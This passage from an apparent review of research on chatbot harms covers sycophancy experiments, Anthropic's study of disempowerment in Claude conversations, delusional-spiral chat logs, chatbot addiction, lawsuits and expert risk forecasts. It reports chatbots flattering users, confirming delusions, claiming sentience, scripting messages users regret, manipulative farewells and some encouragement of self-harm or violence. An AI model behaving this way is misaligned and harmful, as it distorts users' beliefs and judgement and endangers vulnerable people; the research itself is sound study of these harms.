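Flattery can also affect people who never spoke to the chatbot, such as the other person in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in Zhang's experiment, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51 per cent of these people that they were not at fault. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of statements about harmful behaviour, including deception and self-harm.

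Two experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the community had found them at fault, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Participants in both experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the situation.

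| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but still large for a single conversation. The difference is not surprising, because people know much more about their own quarrels than one chatbot can tell them. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why people were less inclined to make peace. The result held across different personalities and attitudes to AI, so it isn't confined to an especially gullible minority.

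Every group in the experiments received advice, so the gap may come partly from the critical chatbot making people feel more at fault, and not only from the flattering one making them feel less so. The real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous. Some participants may have been right all along, in which case a chatbot that talked them into apologising would not have helped them. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone apologised.

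Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This gives companies a reason to keep the flattery, apart from the effect of such ratings on training. It also makes users unlikely to complain, since the people with most reason to object are those the users never apologised to.

### Liking, habit, dependence and exploitation

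Suppose Leo talks to a companion chatbot for forty minutes every evening. A usage log would look the same whether he enjoys it, does it without thinking, can't stop, or stays because the chatbot pleads with him. Studies that treat time spent as a sign of harm, or of satisfaction, don't distinguish between these cases.

Liking is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask Leo how much he enjoyed the conversation. Habit is what he does when nothing makes him stop and decide, so a natural test is how often he opens the app without a reminder, and whether he still opens it after it stops being fun. Kirk's trial could not test this because participants talked on a set schedule. The deactivation experiment comes closer. People who left Instagram and spent all the time they saved on other apps seem to have had a habit of using their phones more than a need for Instagram.

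Leo would be dependent, rather than just in the habit of using the AI, only if he kept using it despite wanting to stop, or despite losing sleep, work or friends because of it. The MIT and OpenAI questionnaires were meant to measure something like this, but their clearest results were correlations with use. Kirk's main measure, sadness when a conversation ends, is too broad to establish dependence, since people are also sad when a good holiday ends.

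A questionnaire about Leo's feelings cannot establish exploitation, which also depends on what the company gains and whether it takes unfair advantage of him. The farewell experiment shows most of the elements of exploitation. The user has said he wants to go, the reply keeps him there without increasing his enjoyment, and the delay earns money for an app that shows adverts. The experiment provides no evidence that the tactic works by using a weakness or need, such as loneliness. Comparing lonely users with others could test this.

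Asking people what they want, as Milli did, would reveal many of these problems, because people dislike both clingy farewells and the angry political tweets that hold their attention. It would not reveal the harm from flattery, because Cheng's participants preferred flattery to honest criticism. Researchers would need to look beyond Leo's ratings to find out whether flattering advice had harmed him. For example, they could check a month later whether he and the friend he quarrelled with were speaking again.

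## What real conversations and case reports show

Records of real conversations can reveal harms that experiments can't test for. No ethics committee would let researchers encourage someone's belief that the police were following them, for example, but chatbots have done this in ordinary use. The records show chatbots confirming delusions, drafting messages that people regret sending and responding badly to people in crisis. Such conversations are a small share of the total. Nobody yet knows how often they cause lasting harm, because the records rarely show what the person was like beforehand, what happened to them later, or how they would have fared without the chatbot.

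### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of such records comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, where an interaction makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or moves their value judgements or actions away from their own values. Two of them also worked on Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment, which is about who controls society, but this study is about individual conversations.

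Suppose Sam has fallen out with his sister over their late father's house and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot could distort his beliefs by telling him she is definitely plotting to cheat him, which it can't know. It could distort his value judgements by calling her toxic when he asks whether she deserves forgiveness, instead of helping him work out what he thinks. It could distort his actions by writing a message that cuts her off, which he sends unchanged.

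Each of these creates only the potential for disempowerment. Perhaps Sam's sister really is cheating him, and he would have judged her and written to her the same way regardless. Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment actualised if Sam ends up with a false belief, or judges or acts against his own values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured potential. They compare this potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which gives the doctor an opportunity to mislead but usually does no harm.

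AI models did the rating to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as routine technical help, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7 per cent of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for all three kinds of potential. A severe rating on beliefs typically required that Claude had confirmed a delusion or conspiracy theory as fact during the conversation and that the user had hardly questioned it. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

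Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus checked for signs that it had been realised, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| What Opus looked for | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
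| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actual distortion of value judgements | None found |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, but less than 1 per cent of those had such potential.

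In the worst conversations about beliefs, a user typically voiced a suspicion or claimed a special spiritual identity, Claude endorsed it emphatically ("CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN"), and the user came back with a bigger claim. Claude seldom invented facts. It much more often agreed with what the user already believed, or gave confident answers about things it couldn't know, such as an ex-partner's feelings. In one group of conversations about dating, Claude wrote users' messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me".

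These patterns look more like sycophancy than like the chatbot that shames Dana into taking a loan, since users mostly asked for the validation, verdicts and scripts they received. The ratings for value judgements are the most debatable. If someone describes a partner who hits them and asks whether that is abuse, "yes" is a good answer, but a classifier for moral verdicts might flag it. Sharma and colleagues believe people have to discover their own values, so they see a risk whenever an AI supplies its values instead, even if those values are good.

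### How far to trust the rates

To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. In a separate test, Haiku's screening discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for potential.

That is good enough to describe broad patterns, but it gives little support for a figure as small as 0.076 per cent, or about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one in 200 of the screened conversations, about 550 of those 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. Opus is also from the same model family as the chatbots it was rating, so it may miss the same problems they do. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

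The researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following advice often don't go back and tell the chatbot. This argument is convincing for messages people regret sending, but less so for beliefs, since someone who thanks Claude for exposing a conspiracy may have believed in it before the conversation. They also had only a handful of known examples to test this part of the classifier on, so it could be overcounting or undercounting.

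Small rates can still mean large numbers. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and that Claude's rate applies to it. The number with severe potential to distort beliefs would then be

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000 \text{ a day}.$$

Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million a conservative assumption, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users.

We can't work out how many people were harmed from the figure of 76,000 conversations a day. Over 30 days, 2.28 million people could each have had one such conversation, or the same 76,000 people could have had one every day. People in the second group would be in much more danger, but the study can't distinguish the two because it looked at each conversation separately. Most of these people may also have come to no harm, because the rating measures only the potential for it. The rate also depends on what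 people use a chatbot for, and could be much higher for a companion app whose users rarely ask about software.

### Users approve, and training doesn't fix it

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than average. So were conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. Users who showed signs of regretting their actions gave much lower ratings. The higher ratings fit Cheng's finding that people prefer flattering advice. But people who rate conversations are unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

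In the same data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have made fewer basic mistakes for people to complain about, which left personal conversations as a larger share of those that users rated.

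Approval like this could teach later models to disempower people, so the researchers tested a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores answers during training. They used 360 artificial conversations chosen as especially likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring reply from samples of different sizes. As the samples grew, disempowering replies should have been selected more often if the model tended to score them above other replies, and less often if it tended to score them below.

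The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and that training seems to have kept it from increasing the share without teaching it to reduce it. The result is approximate because another model classified the replies, and it sometimes classified the same advice differently when one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

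### Nineteen people with delusions

Anthropic's study covers a huge number of conversations but can't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) follows only 19 people across their conversations, using 391,562 messages. These people or their families reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, the Human Line Project. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events the users described. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

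The researchers listed 28 things to look for in a message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model then labelled every message. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 per cent of the time, though agreement was much lower for some items.

Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether AI is sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots portrayed themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages and told users that they or their ideas were very important in 37.5 per cent.

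Constant praise can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a user gives their new theory of gravity a 5 per cent chance of being right, and assumes that the chatbot endorses 90 per cent of good theories and 30 per cent of bad ones. Each endorsement should then triple the odds. If the user treats four endorsements as independent, the odds rise from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81 per cent. But if the chatbot in fact endorses every theory, the user's assumption about it is wrong, the endorsements carry no information, and the chance is still 5 per cent.

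Romance and claims of sentience often occurred together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, because people who already intend to talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic.

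Users in the study expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence only 17 per cent of the time. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17 and 33 per cent. One of the 19 users, who had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

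These percentages describe people who were in the study because something had gone badly wrong. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group of ordinary users. The study therefore can't show how common such cases are, or whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual. For example, the chatbots summarised what the user had said in 36 per cent of their messages, which the researchers count as a sign of sycophancy, although good listeners do it too.

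*DelusionEval* (2026) later tested whether newer chatbots would do better in the same situations. It gave them 589 different conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, then checked their replies for behaviours on Moore's list. The newer chatbots still showed these behaviours. Every chatbot got the same histories, so this comparison is fairer than one between chatbots with different users. But in real spirals an earlier chatbot has often already encouraged the user, so the test is better at showing whether a chatbot can get someone out of a spiral than whether it would have started one.

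### Is heavy use an addiction?

Far more people worry that they use chatbots too much than develop delusions. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They presented the study at CHI 2026, a conference on how people interact with computers. Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms:

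- 109 described being preoccupied with the chatbot.
- 63 said that using it interfered with work, study or other parts of life.
- 45 described failed attempts to cut down.
- 38 described distress when they couldn't use it.

Shen and colleagues divided the cases into three types. In 125 entries, people were absorbed in role-play with fictional characters. In 86 they were attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking it questions. The researchers think the basic attraction in all three is that a chatbot gives people exactly what they want for almost no effort.

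What helped people stop seemed to depend on the type, but the numbers are tiny. Simply trying to quit worked for 13 people and failed for 15. Hobbies and substitutes such as writing stories helped in 18 of 19 cases, mostly among role-players. Spending more time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players.

Companies may sometimes make it harder for users to stop using their chatbots. Character.ai warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this warning manipulative, and it closely resembles the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas tested.

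The study shows that some people feel unable to stop and believe their lives have suffered as a result. It can't show how many, because the researchers searched for words like "addiction" and kept only posts by people who said they had the problem. Given that selection, it's also unsurprising that the posts read like accounts of addiction.

The researchers did not find tolerance in the usual sense, where someone needs more and more to get the same effect. They suggest it may take a different form in chatbot users, who open more conversations at once or use chatbots for more purposes. That is possible, but people also expand their use of any tool they find useful. If researchers redefine a criterion each time the evidence fails to meet it, the claim of addiction becomes very hard to refute.

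Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue against using the word "addiction". They point out that people have often panicked about new technologies, and that researchers had already produced at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on the criteria for drug and alcohol problems. They think calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm and impaired control. The Reddit posts provide some self-reported evidence of both. But they don't establish a distinct disorder, since many of the posters described loneliness or excessive daydreaming, which could be the underlying problem. UBC News's report on the Reddit study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), notes that AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis.

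Some questionnaires don't clearly separate emotional dependence from practical reliance, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026). An accountant who would struggle to finish a tax return without a chatbot might score highly on a question about needing it, and so might someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it. Researchers' definitions of dependence also vary. Those collected in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) include finding it hard to stop, being excessively attached, and feeling incomplete without access to the AI.

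The rest of the research on dependence is mostly weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Experiments have not settled the matter, partly because participants in a four-week ChatGPT trial chose how much to use it (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

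*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, proposes a narrower idea that may be easier to test. It suggests studying people who can't adapt to losing a particular AI companion, even if an equally capable one is available. This would separate the grieving Replika users from the accountant, who could switch chatbots without distress. The editorial presents this as a distinction to test, not an established syndrome.

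### "AI psychosis" in the clinic

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because it is broader and names a symptom rather than suggesting a diagnosis.

Pierre and colleagues published a detailed case report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged this belief and told her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered after hospital treatment but relapsed a few months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulant and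 going back to long sessions with chatbots. Any of these changes could have caused the relapse, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues report that Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is better than relying on cases that made the news. But psychiatrists can only write down what patients mention, and a note that someone talked to a chatbot about their delusion doesn't show whether the delusion or the chatbot use came first.

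Psychosis could easily lead to heavy chatbot use. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and search for the meaning of strange experiences, and they can discuss those experiences with a chatbot at any hour, for as long as they want. Delusions also involved technology long before AI. A 1919 psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Without chatbots, today's patients might have similar delusions about something else.

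Even if the illness comes first, the chatbot may make it worse. Friends and relatives usually question a strange belief, which gives the person some chance to reconsider it. A chatbot that agrees takes that chance away. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose that intensive use can destabilise already vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their article is a viewpoint, not a study of patients, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the chat logs well.

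### What the lawsuits have established

Some of the strongest claims that chatbots cause harm come from lawsuits. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.ai over his suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. That November, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself.

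These complaints are allegations, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Setzer case to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

In January 2026 Character.ai and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed to settle the Setzer case along with several others. A settlement ends a case without any finding about what happened. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and bring bad publicity, so outsiders can't learn much from the settlement about what caused Setzer's death.

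A verdict in a civil case decides whether a company is legally responsible for what happened to particular people, usually by asking what is more likely than not. It does not estimate how many other users are at risk, which researchers also need to know. Still, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal test results, which outside researchers can hardly ever get. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (JCOTS, 2026), from a commission of Virginia's legislature, describes chatbot laws that legislators have proposed without waiting for verdicts.

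### Coincidence, and the records that could rule it out

Some people will develop psychosis while using chatbots even if chatbots are harmless. Each year, around 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be about 200,000 people a year. Many of them would talk to ChatGPT as they were becoming ill, and some of the transcripts would look terrible.

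A thousand case reports are therefore compatible with ChatGPT having either no effect or a serious effect on the rate of psychosis. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 10 per cent, there would be 20,000 extra cases a year, and no doctor could tell which cases it had caused.

Trials of the usual size can't settle this. Among 981 people over four weeks, the expected number of new cases of psychosis is about 0.02. But AI companies have enough users to run a trial that could. Suppose a company recruited ten million volunteers and gave a random half of them a chatbot that challenged delusional claims more firmly. At the usual rate, about 1,250 people in the other half would develop psychosis within a year. If the safeguard prevented a tenth of cases, the protected half would have 1,125. The gap of 125 is about 2.6 times the typical difference from chance alone,

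$$\frac{1250 - 1125}{\sqrt{1250 + 1125}} \approx 2.6,$$

so the trial would probably detect the benefit.

To learn who became ill, the company would need to link chat records to medical records with people's consent. This would seriously intrude on their privacy, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to agree. The company would also need a plan for helping participants whose messages showed they were in danger.

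Dated records would be useful even without a trial. If a person's long night-time sessions began months before their first symptoms, reverse causation would be less likely. It would still be possible, because poor sleep can be an early sign of psychosis. Researchers could also compare the same person's health in periods of heavy and light use, which would remove the effect of anything about the person that stays constant. When a company releases a new model or a memory feature to some users before others, the users still waiting can serve as a comparison group, provided the company doesn't choose who gets it first based on how they use the product.

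Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that ended without harm. Those cases matter because a warning sign is useful only if it is more common among people who are later harmed than among people who aren't. For instance, claims of sentience appeared in nearly all of the 19 logs, but they may also appear in the logs of thousands of people who enjoy science fiction and are well.

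Good records would also include people whom chatbots help. In one randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for treatment, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or a companion app. Still, general chatbots probably help some people through a bad night, and those people have no reason to appear in a lawsuit, a support group or a psychiatrist's notes.

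## What experts, forecasters and official bodies judge likely

Nobody has the records to show how much lasting harm chatbots do, so governments and companies rely heavily on expert judgement. Many experts take seriously the catastrophes that humanity would survive, but the best-known estimates either combine them with extinction or leave them out. Most existing rules also deal better with sudden harm than with slow harm.

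### One number for two outcomes

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, run by the research group AI Impacts. About 15 per cent of those invited responded, 2,778 people in all. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

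Suppose one researcher gives extinction a 9 per cent chance and permanent disempowerment 1 per cent, while another gives extinction 1 per cent and disempowerment 9 per cent. Both answer 10 per cent, although the first mostly worries that everyone will die and the second that people will live on without power. We can't tell from the answers which worry is more common. The word "similarly" makes the answers even harder to interpret, since each respondent has to decide how bad disempowerment must be to count.

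Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. The wording, or chance differences between the groups, therefore affected the answers at least as much as any considered estimate did.

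The survey separately asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-nine per cent of respondents thought manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. These ratings don't measure likelihood, since someone can be very concerned about an unlikely event. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

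Surveys still often ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In February 2026, 59 people at a private summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One put extinction alone below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. People who work on existential risk can be expected to give high estimates, but the comments show that respondents interpreted the question differently.

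### Catastrophes measured in deaths

Forecasting tournaments define their terms much more precisely. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. For AI, the specialists' median forecasts by 2100 were 12 per cent for a catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction. Taken at face value, the forecasts mean that specialists expected about three quarters of such catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 people alive.

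The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which 22 people discussed why the two kinds of forecaster disagree. The concerned group gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12 per cent. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", defined as a world population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent dictatorship over a rich world of eight billion people.

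The Forecasting Research Institute collected the newest forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. In the rapid world, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| What the panel forecast | Experts' median |
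|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| The same, rapid progress | 10% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040, rapid progress | About 25% |

Only the last row measures a political outcome that people live through. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian now, so reaching four would require two of the other eight, all democracies, to become authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI progress, the experts expected the number to stay at about two. The difference is good evidence that they think rapid progress threatens democracy, but it is far from a forecast of lock-in, because a country that becomes authoritarian by 2040 could be free again by 2060.

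Forecasts based on deaths can miss catastrophes that people survive. An AI takeover that killed 5 per cent of humanity would not meet the 10 per cent threshold, and gradual disempowerment might kill nobody. But a pandemic that killed 12 per cent of people would meet it, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. The threshold is useful because observers can check whether it has been crossed, while a loss of control is much harder to verify.

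The public thought the smaller event less likely than the specialists did, giving it a 35 per cent chance where superforecasters gave it 70. But public estimates of remote risks depend heavily on how the question is asked. In earlier work, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million when researchers changed the example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages.

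### Rating the risks one by one

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk separately. The survey ran for up to three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers after each round. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 per cent took part. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, with 80 claiming expertise on the concentration of power and 127 on the loss of human agency.

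For the main question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. On average, they gave catastrophic harm from power centralisation an 18 per cent chance, compared with 11 per cent if "pragmatic" safeguards were in place. For catastrophic harm from AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the averages were about 17 per cent without those safeguards and 9 per cent with them.

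"Catastrophic" has a much broader meaning here than in the panel's forecasts, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside them. It covers over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses (about 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output), a global breakdown of truth and trust, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The 18 per cent could therefore come from experts who expect an expensive scandal, experts who expect permanent dictatorship, or a mix of both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

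The two sets of forecasts are closer than they look. The panel's experts gave the smaller AI-driven event a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 per cent chance by 2031, similar to the Delphi study's figures for its most serious risks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has no separate category for manipulation. The definitions it lists put propaganda under "influence at scale", individual scams under fraud, emotional dependence under overreliance, and an AI's persuasive ability under dangerous capabilities. The study separates the causes of harm, but its top level combines very different outcomes, much as AI Impacts did.

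The severity scale also has no column for autonomy or mental health. Its ten columns include deaths, money, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. An expert who expects a billion people to become miserably dependent on companion chatbots would have to record that as a financial loss or a violation of rights. This may help explain why overreliance ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns the scale didn't capture, or may have given more weight to prominent risks outside their own fields. Of all the experts, 22 per cent included influence at scale in their top three and 23.5 per cent included power centralisation.

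People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than average, and these experts had no track record as forecasters. But other experts share their concern about political power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, respondents' top concerns included democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them.

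### What the disagreements are about

More evidence could settle some of these disputes, but others depend on values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly over forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks persuasive AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Beth Barnes's scenario also includes such filters, but there they help trap people among those who already agree with them.

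Definitions and values mattered much more in arguments about AI companionship than in those about existential risk. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cites reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good people were hoping for. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about relationships contradicted each other in only 26 per cent of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues compared, against 82 per cent for existential risk. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that better forecasting won't settle whether mass attachment to chatbots would be a catastrophe.

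### The international assessment

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an official scientific consensus. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It reviews the evidence without recommending policies.

On manipulation, the report concludes that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. It finds documented real-world cases of manipulation with AI, but no sign that this is widespread. The first conclusion already looks too cautious, because in Hackenburg's later experiments AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation.

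On autonomy, it finds early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept AI answers without enough scrutiny. It notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of those users show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people.

The report treats manipulation as malicious use, loss of control as a malfunction, and threats to autonomy as a systemic risk. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it makes harm that crosses the categories easy to overlook. For example, a chatbot that learns to flatter people because they reward flattery has no malicious user, and it isn't malfunctioning, because it is behaving as it was trained to.

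Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may allow harm to society in the meantime. The dilemma is especially hard for slow harms, since people may depend on the systems that caused them by the time the evidence is conclusive.

### What would make a company or government act

Companies and governments have adopted very different triggers for action.

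| Rule | What triggers it | Would slow, cumulative harm count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | A model that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour, leading to severe harm | Possibly, but the tests are short | Voluntary, exploratory |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing specific to persuasion | Only if it is severe and can't be remedied | Voluntary; persuasion removed in April 2025 |
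| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Yes, if it distorts particular people's decisions | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A model that could help distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | Partly | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties |
| California's companion chatbot law | Mainly talk of suicide, a user who might mistake the bot for a person, or a known child user | Hardly | Binding since January 2026 |

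King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold doesn't exclude slow harm, but DeepMind's experiments measure the effect of a single conversation, so a model could pass and still change its users over a year. The threshold also leaves out unintended flattery because it focuses on misuse.

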